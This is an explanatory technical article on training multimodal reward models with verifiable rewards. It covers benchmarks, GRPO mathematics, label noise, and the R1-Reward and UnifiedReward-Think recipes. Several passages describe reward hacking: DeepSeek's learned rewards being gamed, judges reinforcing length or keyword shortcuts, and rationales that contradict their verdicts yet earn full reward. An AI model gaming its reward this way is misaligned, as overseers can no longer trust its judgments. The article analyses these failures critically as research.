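# Training multimodal reward models with verifiable rewards, and the shortage of labelled preferences

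## What a multimodal reward model is and how it is tested

A multimodal reward model estimates which outputs people would prefer when a task involves images or video. It usually begins as a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers then train it further on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label that marks the better one. The idea came from text-only models. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define a reward model as a learned function that predicts a score for human preference or for quality on a task. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method associated with reward models, from text chatbots to a model that also takes images.

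*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) gives an example in which a photograph shows two red traffic signals with a sign between them, and the arrows on the sign point straight ahead, left and right. The prompt asks how many directions a car waiting at the light could take once it turns green. One response answers three and cites the sign, while the other answers two. Human annotators chose "three", and a reward model that receives the photograph, the question and both answers should prefer it too. The text alone is not enough to determine the correct answer, since many junctions have two exits, although a judge that merely favours longer answers would also get this pair right.

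During training, a vision-language model answers the traffic-light question many times, the reward model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. After training, the reward model can also pick the best of several answers to one question, which is called best-of-N selection. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) sampled eight answers per question from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, on a test of college-level questions about images. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose among the eight, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

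A reward model can also filter training data. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) had a model generate N outputs for a prompt, grouped them into N/2 pairs, and used their reward model to pick a winner and a loser from each pair. The reward model then scored every output separately. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser became a new preference pair, with no human involved.

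### Scores and written verdicts

To build a scalar reward model, also called a discriminative one, engineers remove the layer with which a vision-language model chooses its next word. They put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number, r. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

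The sigmoid function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer the chosen response. Suppose the model gives the chosen response, "three directions", a score of 2.0 and the rejected response, "two directions", a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would produce the same loss, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

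A generative reward model keeps the original word-choosing layer and writes its verdict as text. In the basic version, described in *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the prompt and both responses and outputs a token for A or B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If "three directions" is response A and the model gives A a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. Many generative models write a rationale before the verdict, in this case perhaps a description of the sign and its arrows. Since 2025, developers have trained these models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a verdict that matches the stored label.

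In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid model that writes a critique of a response and then uses the critique to score it. On the stricter of their two measures, critique training raised the result from 50% to 67%. Supplying human-written critiques at test time raised it to 87%, so most of the remaining errors came from bad critiques rather than bad scoring.

The most obvious difference between the types is how much computation they need. To find the best of eight answers, a scalar model runs one pass per answer and writes no text. Its eight scores always form a consistent ranking. A pairwise judge needs seven comparisons in a knockout, or 28 if it compares every pair, and it may write a rationale for each. It can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and its verdict can change when the two responses swap places. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) speeds up scalar scoring by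 up to N times by scoring all N responses in one pass. However, a scalar model gives no reasons for its scores, while a generative judge that picks the wrong traffic answer may have written that it saw two arrows.

Neither type is clearly more accurate overall. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them using about 200,000 preference pairs and the same training protocol. The figures below are plain averages over categories on two test sets described in the next pages.

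| Type of reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6% | 64.5% |
| Critique, then score | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| Generative, verdict only | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Generative with rationale, before reinforcement learning | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Generative with rationale, after reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 82.2% |

The scalar model's weaknesses on Multimodal RewardBench were concentrated in two areas. It scored 49.3% on code and 42.9% on social bias, where guessing would earn 50%, while the reasoning model scored 79.6% and 99.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the scalar model lacked training data in those areas rather than the capacity to learn them, but the comparison does not test this. They later built their own system as a scalar model, largely because it takes little compute to run. Wang and colleagues also trained both types on identical multimodal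 data. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model was slightly ahead at 4 billion parameters (61.2% to 60.5%) and behind at 8 billion (64.3% to 66.6%). These differences are too small to be a good reason for choosing either type.

### Judging answers and judging pictures

The traffic-light pair is an example of visual understanding, where the question includes an image and the candidates are text. Video understanding uses a video instead of an image. In visual generation, the prompt is a written description, such as one of a junction with a three-way arrow sign between two red lights, and the candidates are two images or two videos that different generators produced from it.

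The two kinds of task require overlapping skills, since a judge has to count the arrows in both. But a generated picture can match its description and still look ugly or have a warped signal pole, and people's votes reflect that too. Wang, Zang and colleagues trained one model for all of these tasks on roughly 236,000 examples, expecting that training on one task would help with the others. A reward model's score on understanding tasks still doesn't measure how well it judges generation, and the main test sets keep the two separate.

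### Four recurring test sets

The three test sets for understanding are VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which came with the *MM-RLHF* dataset. GenAI-Bench is the usual choice for generation. Jiang, Ku and colleagues assembled it from votes on a public website in *GenAI Arena* (2024).

| Test set | Size | Categories | Who supplied the labels | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
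| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 pairs | General 183, hallucination 749, reasoning 318 | Existing preference datasets or GPT-4o drafts; five graduate students checked them | 50% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs | Correctness 623, preference 654, knowledge 630, reasoning 1,096, safety 1,008, visual question answering 1,200 | Paid experts for 2,421 pairs; existing reference answers for the rest | 50% |
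| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 pairs | Multiple choice, long answers, short answers, safety, video | Annotators of the MM-RLHF dataset | 50% per pair |
| GenAI-Bench | About 3,700 votes | Image generation 1,700, image editing 900, video generation 1,100 | Visitors to the website | About 25% |

Li and colleagues built **VL-RewardBench** to be hard. Most of its pairs test whether a judge notices a hallucination, which is a statement that the image does not support. For the general and hallucination categories, they ran four small vision-language models over existing preference data and kept only the pairs that all four judged wrongly. Human checking cut these from 3,785 to 932. For reasoning, commercial models wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and checking reduced 1,204 pairs to 318. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators' agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance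 and 1 is perfect.

Because of this selection, a model can score below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, scores 28.3% because the set consists largely of its own mistakes. On randomly drawn pairs with the same mix of tasks, Google's Gemini models exceeded 95%. A score of 65% on VL-RewardBench therefore reflects performance on difficult cases, not everyday ones. The public release contains 1,247 pairs according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), slightly fewer than the count in the VL-RewardBench paper.

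Papers report two accuracy figures for this test set. Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that the model judges correctly. Macro accuracy is the average of the three category scores, so the 183 general pairs count for a third of the result instead of 15%. GPT-4o scored 49.1% on general prompts, 67.6% on hallucination and 70.5% on reasoning. Its macro accuracy is therefore (49.1 + 67.6 + 70.5)/3 = 62.4%. Its published overall accuracy is higher, at 65.8%, because 60% of the pairs are in the hallucination category.

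Choosing between overall and macro scores can reverse a ranking. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists the scalar model IXC-2.5-Reward at 66.2% overall and 68.6% macro. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2% and 62.5% in the original evaluation, which puts it one point ahead overall but six points behind on macro. The choice can also change the size of a lead. Skywork-VL-Reward, another scalar model, leads IXC-2.5-Reward by 6.8 points overall but by only 0.3 on macro.

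Some tables mix overall accuracy with macro averages. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues list an average of 50.15% for their own model next to macro averages for the competing models, but *Learning What Matters* reports that 50.15% as overall accuracy. The macro average would be 51.0%. The error hardly matters here, because GPT-4o scores 62.4% in the same table. However, that gap means the results on this test set don't support their summary, which describes results comparable to or better than GPT-4o's on both test sets.

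**Multimodal RewardBench** is larger and broader. Specialists at $250 an hour labelled the general, knowledge and mathematics pairs, including the traffic-light example. These pairs make up 46% of the total, so the description "expert-annotated" applies to less than half of the benchmark. Three people judged each of these pairs, and the majority decided. The other pairs reuse answers from older datasets. In the bias portion, for instance, the prompt might ask whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the right answer is always "unclear". A judge that has learned to favour that word gets full marks, so a score of 99.6% on this portion may reflect only that habit.

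Scores on this benchmark are also hard to compare over time. The licence on a set of hateful memes kept 500 toxicity pairs out of the public release, leaving 4,711. Those pairs were among the hardest: GPT-4o scored 58.8% on them and 71.5% on the whole set. Without them, its overall score would be about 72.8%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that its overall figure omits these pairs, and other papers calculate the average differently. *MSRL* lists GPT-4o at 74.9%, the plain mean of four columns, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 91.1% on the same basis. The best result in the original evaluation was 72%. Most of the rise from 72% to 91.1% is real progress, but a few points may come from how the averages were calculated.

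**MM-RLHF-RewardBench** has only 170 pairs, which makes its scores imprecise. It reports ordinary accuracy and a stricter measure, Acc+, which counts a prompt as correct only if the model gets every pair for that prompt right. Random scores produce the right order one time in six for a prompt with three responses, and one time in 24 for a prompt with four. The published Acc+ values are consistent with about 46 prompts, so a single prompt moves the score by roughly two percentage points. Even on ordinary accuracy, a model at 85% has a margin of error of about five points either way. The pairs also come from the MM-RLHF dataset, so the benchmark favours models that learned from the same annotators. Its video portion is smaller still, and *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises the benchmark for its limited coverage.

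**GenAI-Bench** is a looser test, based on the preferences of website visitors. A visitor typed a prompt, saw the outputs of two unnamed generators, and voted for the left one, the right one, a tie, or "both are bad". A judge has to match one of these four labels, so guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4o averaged 49.2% and scored 45.6% on image generation. Some of the shortfall is due to unreliable votes. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 303 votes and found 76% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 7% wrong.

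Later papers report much higher scores for the same judge. In *MSRL*, GPT-4o scores 59.6% on GenAI-Bench's image generation task and 63.5% on video, against 45.6% and 48.5% in the original. The most likely explanation is that the later protocol drops ties and leaves a two-way choice, which would double the score expected from guessing, to 50%. If so, 59.6% is less impressive than the original 45.6%, because it is only about ten points above chance instead of twenty.

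## How a human preference is turned into a checkable reward

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards began with tasks whose answers a short program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, introduced the name, abbreviated RLVR. It kept the reinforcement learning step from earlier recipes but replaced the reward model with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the stored one, and gives 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise. For instructions with a testable constraint, such as a minimum length, a small program checks whether the response complies. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Adding a reward model's scores to those of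 the verification function gave worse results than using the function alone.

Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards on a much larger scale. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model trained this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the stored one or, for code, whether the program passed a set of tests. The format reward went to outputs that put their reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this training because of reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good.

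No rule of this kind exists for helpfulness or harmlessness, so DeepSeek still used reward models for those. It used them only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. Better reward models would therefore be valuable, and researchers soon tried to build them with RLVR.

### From answers to verdicts

Training a judge with RLVR is an odd use of the method because it uses human preferences as the answer key. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes RLVR as replacing pairwise human preferences with programmatic checks, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise contrasts automatically checkable signals with human preference models.

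*S2J* (2025) gives the reward formula for text-only judges. The reward is 1 if the label predicted after the rationale matches the stored label, and 0 otherwise. The content of the rationale does not affect the reward.

The multimodal version adds images or video to the input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained a judge called UnifiedReward-Think with the sum of two rewards:

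r = r(format) + r(accuracy)

The format reward is 1 if the output has one pair of tags around the rationale and another around the verdict. The accuracy reward is 1 if the text between the verdict tags exactly matches the stored label (for example, that the first image is better). Each is 0 otherwise.

In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues use the same sum. Their prompt template requires the judge to write a rationale that identifies the type of task, describes the image, comments on the responses, compares them and draws a conclusion, followed by a verdict of A or B. The judge may not call both responses good or both bad, and must disregard their order and length. For the traffic-light photograph, an output that follows this structure earns 2 if it ends in A ("three directions") and 1 if it ends in B.

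The photograph could also train a vision-language model directly, without preferences. The model would answer the question, and a rule would compare its answer with "three". *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, covers this kind of RLVR. For reading text in an image, the reward falls with the number of character edits that separate the output from the correct text. For locating objects, the reward depends on how well the predicted boxes overlap the correct ones. This training produces a model that answers questions about images rather than a judge that compares answers. Checkers can also fail. One language model used as a checker accepted "a correct number between 0 and 10" as the answer to a counting question. In another run, a weak checker for questions about several images caused performance to collapse across all subjects.

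### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of these judges learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids that cost by sampling a group of outputs for the same prompt and comparing each one with the group's average. Training maximises

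J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KLᵢₜ } ]

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

E is the average over training prompts, and G is the number of outputs sampled for each one. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64, *DeepSeek-R1* 16 and *MSRL* 8. |oᵢ| is the length of output oᵢ in tokens, and dividing by it keeps a long rationale from counting for more than a short one.

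The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better or worse an output scored than the rest of its group. Every token in the output receives the same advantage, from the first word of the rationale to the verdict.

The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability that the updated model gives to token t, divided by the probability under the model that produced the sample. A positive advantage pushes the ratio up and a negative one pushes it down, while the clip limits how far one batch of samples can move it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old model gave a word in a correct rationale a probability of 0.20. If the update raises that to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25. The clip caps it at 1.2, so a further increase adds nothing to the objective. Because the objective takes the minimum, the clip only removes the incentive to go further in the favoured direction, and a token that an update has moved the wrong way still gets the full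 correction.

The last term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before this training. For each token, the penalty is q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability divided by the new model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the new model has doubled a token's probability, q is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19, which the weight β scales down. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* sets it to 0.001.

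Two of the papers on multimodal judges print objectives that would not work as written. The loss in *MSRL* has a sign that would reward drift, and the formula for UnifiedReward-Think puts no limit on how far an update can lower the probability of a low-scoring output. Both groups trained with GRPO, so these are probably misprints.

Suppose a judge writes eight outputs about the traffic-light pair. All eight have a valid format, six choose A and two choose B, so six get a reward of 2 and two get a reward of 1. The mean reward is 14/8 = 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct output gets an advantage of (2 − 1.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (1 − 1.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The format reward doesn't affect these advantages, because adding the same point to every output leaves the standard deviation and each reward's distance from the mean unchanged. It matters only while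 some outputs still break the format.

| Verdicts matching the label, out of 8 | Advantage of a matching output | Advantage of a non-matching output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

The rarer outcome always gets an advantage of larger magnitude. When all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, whether the verdicts are right or wrong. The formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. Unanimous verdicts become common as a judge improves. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all eight agree on 43% of pairs. The GLM developers had the same problem on their checkable tasks, where after 200 steps their model already answered more than half of the prompts with over 90%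 accuracy. Some recipes for training judges therefore select hard examples.

### What the rule checks

Calling a reward "verifiable" is reasonable in mathematics because the stored answer is nearly always correct, a lucky guess is unlikely, and a model that reaches the right number has probably done most of the working correctly. Each of these reasons is weaker for human preferences.

The rule for a judge checks whether its verdict agrees with a label, not whether the label is right. A stored answer to an arithmetic problem can be wrong too, but anyone can redo the sum and correct it. A preference label may record a majority among three annotators, one website visitor's vote or another model's opinion, and competent annotators often disagree. Unlike the label for the traffic-light pair, which rests on a fact, a label for two attractive pictures of the same junction may have no basis beyond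 the votes.

Guessing also earns much more reward when the verdict can only be A or B. A coin flip earns the accuracy reward half the time, so a guessing judge that uses a valid format averages 1.5 out of a possible 2. The GLM developers converted multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank ones to remove this source of noise, but a choice between two responses can't be converted that way. Each verdict also carries at most one bit of information, so the labels for 20,000 pairs contain at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes.

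Lucky guesses mainly slow learning. Over many pairs, the rationales behind them receive negative advantages as often as positive ones, so the effects roughly cancel. Shortcuts are more harmful because GRPO consistently reinforces them. If the longer response wins 60% of the time in the training data, a judge that always picks the longer one earns more reward than a judge that guesses, and GRPO will strengthen that habit. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise the binary accuracy reward because a model can earn it by guessing or by following superficial patterns.

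Finally, a correct verdict can follow a bad rationale. All tokens in an output share one advantage, so a rationale that misreads the sign but ends in A is reinforced as much as one that reads it correctly. *MSRL* contains an example, although Wang and colleagues present it as a success. The judge compares two responses to a question about what protects a building from the people outside, and both say a barrier or fence. The judge describes the building in the photograph as historic, then marks response B down for treating it as historic, on the grounds that the image does not support this. It also criticises response A for speculating about construction work, then praises it for avoiding unnecessary assumptions. The verdict is A, so the output earns full reward if the stored label is A.

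*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes the same problem in multimodal models trained on checkable answers, which can earn the reward even when their reasoning does not support the answer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measured how well reward models' rationales matched human reasons, and found that the match declined when training rewarded only the verdict. Requiring both a correct verdict and a correct rationale raised the measure from 25% to 37%, so most of the reasoning still did not match.

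In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang and colleagues check a model's rationales by rule. The model judges whether a single image fits its prompt, and if it judges that the image doesn't fit, it must draw a box around the error. The reward depends on how well the box overlaps an annotated one. After training, two models' scores on a visual verification benchmark rose from 65.0% to 66.1% and from 65.4% to 67.1%, but these before-and-after comparisons don't isolate the benefit of checking the rationale. Rewarding written explanations instead, with another language model as the checker, gave almost identical scores but took about a thousand times longer per reward. The box-based reward also needs annotated boxes, which adds to the labelling work. Other developers have tried a less demanding consistency reward, which checks whether the rationale and verdict agree.

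### What wrong labels do

The effect of wrong labels on the reward is easy to calculate. If a judge is right with probability a, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, then

expected accuracy reward = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge averages 0.90 instead of 1, or 1.90 with the format reward, while a guesser still averages 0.50. The gap between them shrinks from 0.50 to 0.40, and would be 0.25 if 25% of labels were wrong. A judge that averages well above 0.90 on data with 10% label error must have memorised or predicted some of the errors.

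On a mislabelled pair, all eight of a perfect judge's verdicts miss the label, so every advantage is zero and the lower reward does not by itself make the judge worse. A nearly perfect judge is more at risk, because if seven of its verdicts are right and one is wrong, only the wrong one matches the label, and it gets an advantage of +2.65.

Researchers disagree about whether such pushes do lasting damage. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled GRPO with a checker that sometimes rewards bad outputs and sometimes fails to reward good ones. They found that the direction of learning depends on J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate). If both rates are 10%, J is 0.8. When J is above zero, their model predicts that the checker's errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up. In experiments on Python programming, accuracy rose when J was positive and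 fell when it was negative, as predicted.

Unlike this random noise, a wrong preference label stays wrong for all eight outputs and every time the pair comes up again, so J is −1 for that pair. The theory is then reassuring only if the judge learns something from the correctly labelled pairs that also applies to the mislabelled ones.

Experiments with fixed wrong answers disagree about how much harm they do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common mistake. With up to 30% of answers wrong, results for most combinations of model and subject stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%. Zhu and Kang are more pessimistic in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They showed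 that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in an influential earlier experiment were correct. With a cleaned set, accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Five algorithms meant to improve GRPO did not fix the problem.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human mistakes, using a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. Correcting the data improved accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1%, but 62% of the examples needed correction, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a 10% error rate. At that rate, the two studies' results are roughly consistent in showing a small loss.

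Neither study used preference labels, and two-way verdicts could be more vulnerable to labelling errors, because when a label is wrong, every mistaken verdict matches it. Even so, a 10% rate of random errors would probably harm a judge only modestly. Systematic errors are a greater concern. If annotators consistently favour confident wording over accuracy, the judge can learn to do the same, and its reward will rise as it does.

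### The case for exploring rationales

Defenders of this training can accept that the labels are crude, because supervised training on the same labels also gets at most one bit per pair and is exposed to the same mistakes. The UnifiedReward-Think paper (Wang et al.) argues that RLVR makes better use of the label, because supervised training only imitates set answers, while GRPO has the model try different lines of reasoning and keeps those that lead to correct verdicts. GRPO is also more practical because it needs only the label, and large preference datasets rarely include good rationales, which are expensive to write by hand.

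The evidence for this is decent but incomplete. *MSRL* did not use the synthetic rationales that came with its text dataset, because its developers had observed that large-scale supervised training generalised less well than reinforcement learning. In the *BaseReward* comparison, reinforcement learning improved the rationale-writing judge on both test sets, but on VL-RewardBench the judge still trailed the scalar model, which writes no rationales.

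Exploration also has limits. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning improved the majority answer across many samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was right. This suggests that training made good answers more frequent without adding new abilities. The model in *Rate or Fate?* has the same limit, since an output that starts with zero probability is never sampled or rewarded. A model that cannot solve a mathematics problem gets no reward from it, but a judge that cannot read the arrows on a traffic sign will still be right about half the time, and GRPO will reinforce whatever it wrote on those occasions.

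A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rationales have improved. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compared RLVR with and without written reasoning on a range of tasks. Training without reasoning produced similar gains on tasks where the trained model's reasoning had little influence on its answers. Running the same comparison on a multimodal judge would show how much of its improvement comes from exploring rationales and how much from extra practice at matching labels.

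## Reinforcement learning recipes for judges that reason, and their results

An off-the-shelf vision-language model is a poor starting point for reinforcement learning on preference labels, because its earlier training rarely involved comparing two answers in a fixed format. Most developers therefore begin with a cold start, in which the model learns to imitate example rationales, and add the accuracy reward afterwards. Two groups published recipes that follow this pattern in May 2025, and it is still in use. *RoboJudge* (2026), which trains a judge for generated videos of robots, uses one pass of supervised training and then 200 steps of GRPO. Its reward is 1 if the predicted score exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so a slightly wrong score gets the same reward as a very wrong one.

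### R1-Reward and its hard pairs

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on about 200,000 preference pairs. Roughly half came from MM-RLHF, which has human labels. The rest came from four other public datasets, including RLAIF-V and VL-Feedback, whose labels come from AI models. The researchers balanced the data so that the preferred response comes first in half the pairs, which stops the judge from earning extra reward by always picking the first response.

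GPT-4o supplied the rationales for the cold start by comparing the two responses in each pair, with up to three attempts to match the stored label. The smaller model learned to imitate GPT-4o's outputs in one pass over the data. It then trained with reinforcement learning for five passes over only the hard pairs, those GPT-4o got wrong on its first attempt, including any it never got right. The two stages took about 20 hours on four GPUs.

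This measure of difficulty is crude. The developers ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most probable next word every time, so repeated attempts usually produce almost the same output. Most of the hard pairs are therefore probably ones where GPT-4o disagreed with the label. Zhang and colleagues take such disagreement as a sign that the two responses are close in quality, but the label could also be wrong.

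Suppose that a fraction e of all labels are wrong, and that GPT-4o is right with probability a, whether or not the label is. Among the pairs on which it disagrees with the label, the mislabelled share is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 10% of labels are wrong and GPT-4o is right 80% of the time, the share of wrong labels among the pairs where GPT-4o disagrees with the label is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 31%, three times the rate in the full dataset. If GPT-4o is right 90% of the time, the share is 50%, so a more accurate filtering model raises the share of wrong labels. As a rough indication of the scale, VL-RewardBench's checkers discarded about three quarters of the pairs that the filtering models had all judged wrongly, although they may have discarded some for reasons other than a bad label.

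R1-Reward improved by training on its hard pairs, so most of their labels were probably right. But some of the training must have pushed the judge towards wrong labels, and relabelling a few hundred of the pairs by hand would show how much.

### Two sources of instability

The developers first tried Reinforce++, an algorithm related to PPO that normalises advantages across a whole batch instead of within the group of outputs for one prompt. Training collapsed at around step 150, and the model began to produce garbled text up to its maximum output length. They identified two causes.

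One is the normalisation, because most verdicts in a batch are correct late in training and the standard deviation of the rewards becomes very small. With 255 rewards of 1 and a single 0, it is about 0.06, so each correct output gets an advantage of +0.06 and the wrong one gets about −16. In general, a single failure among N outputs gets an advantage of −√(N − 1). In a GRPO group of eight that is only −2.65, so this problem mainly affects methods that normalise over large batches.

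Zhang and colleagues fixed it with a three-sigma filter, which sets any advantage above 3 or below −3 to zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, the filter would have no effect in a group of ten or fewer. In a batch of 256, it zeroes the advantage of every wrong verdict if there are 25 or fewer of them, so a judge that is right more than about 90% of the time would stop learning from its mistakes. This is useful if the remaining mistakes are really label errors, but otherwise it discards valid training signal.

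The other cause is the probability ratio between the updated model and the model that produced the sample. PPO's clip does not limit the correction when an update has moved a token's probability the wrong way. In the developers' example, a token with an advantage of −1 rises from a probability of 0.005% to 90%, so the ratio and the loss are both nearly 20,000. Their fix, pre-clipping, restricts the ratio to between 0.001 and 1,000 before the rest of the calculation. A token beyond those limits stops contributing to the update, because its capped ratio no longer changes with the model. The limits are loose enough that pre-clipping does not affect another token in the same example, which has a loss of 67.

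Large ratios were a particular risk because the recipe set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero. Reinforce++ with both fixes is called StableReinforce. On VL-RewardBench, macro accuracy was 64.1% after the cold start and 71.4% after StableReinforce. It reached 67.8% without the filter and 66.9% without pre-clipping. Both fixes seem worthwhile in this setting, but not every judge needs them. UnifiedReward-Think was trained with ordinary GRPO, using groups of eight and a drift penalty.

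### The consistency reward

During training, R1-Reward's rationale would sometimes conclude that response 2 was better, and its verdict would then name response 1. The accuracy reward permits this because it ignores the rationale. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, check whether the verdict follows from the rationale. The full reward is

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

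where each term is 1 or 0.

| Verdict matches the label | Verdict follows from the rationale | Valid format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1.5 |
| Yes | No | No | 1.0 |
| No | Yes or no | No | 0 |

Consistency adds to the reward only when the verdict is correct. If the formula added the three rewards together, a wrong verdict with a matching rationale would receive 1.0, half the maximum.

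For the traffic-light pair, a rationale that counts three arrows and prefers "three directions" earns 2.0, but so does one that miscounts the arrows and prefers the same response for its confident tone, because the checker does not test whether the rationale is true. The reward is no longer purely rule-based, since a learned model controls a quarter of the maximum. The developers call the consistency reward necessary and report that judges trained without it hallucinated too much for stable evaluation, but they do not quantify the benefit.

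### How good R1-Reward is

R1-Reward averaged 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, 10.3 points above the 71.9% of the best earlier models. The abstract gives this lead as 14.3%, which is the relative improvement. In the paper's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than R1-Reward on knowledge (78.1% against 74.9%) and GPT-4o scored slightly higher on visual question answering, although the paper describes R1-Reward as the best model in every category.

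R1-Reward's published overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench is 71.9%, which does not match its category scores of 63.8% on general prompts, 85.7% on hallucination and 64.8% on reasoning. Weighting those scores by the number of pairs in each category gives 77.2%. Macro accuracy is the safer figure because it is calculated from the category scores alone. By that measure, R1-Reward leads IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar model trained on over a million examples, by only 1.4 points.

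On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, R1-Reward scored 80.6%, slightly below the 82% of the older MM-RLHF judge. Zhang and colleagues point out that the older judge's training data closely resembles this test set, but R1-Reward also trained on the whole MM-RLHF dataset.

Taking the majority of 15 sampled verdicts per pair raised macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.4% to 76.4%, using roughly 15 times the compute. The paper also reports that at least one of the 15 verdicts is right on nearly every pair. Fifteen coin tosses would include the right answer for 99.997% of pairs, so this result doesn't support the paper's claim that the model could potentially classify every pair correctly.

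### UnifiedReward-Think's three stages

UnifiedReward-Think started from UnifiedReward, a model that could already judge. Wang and colleagues then added written reasoning in three stages:

1. **Cold start.** GPT-4o wrote rationales for image generation pairs, and the model imitated about 5,000 that ended in the correct verdict.
2. **Rejection sampling.** The model wrote its own rationales for about 100,000 pairs covering the understanding and generation of images and video. The developers kept the outputs with correct verdicts and used them for more supervised training.
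3. **GRPO.** The model practised on the pairs it had judged wrongly, with eight outputs per pair and rewards for format and accuracy.

GRPO improves the model little on pairs it already judges reliably, so this division saves computation. It also concentrates mislabelled pairs in the last stage, for the same reason that R1-Reward's filter does.

The rationales follow a template in which the judge scores each candidate on several dimensions, adds up the scores, and picks the higher total. Wang and colleagues argue that this ties the verdict to the reasoning, so that a correct verdict implicitly validates the rationale. The template does make verdict and rationale more likely to agree, but it can't ensure that the scores are sensible. In one of their examples, the judge compares two pictures of a boy eating ramen and marks one down on semantic consistency, aesthetics, and authenticity, each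 time for its focus on the boy's face.

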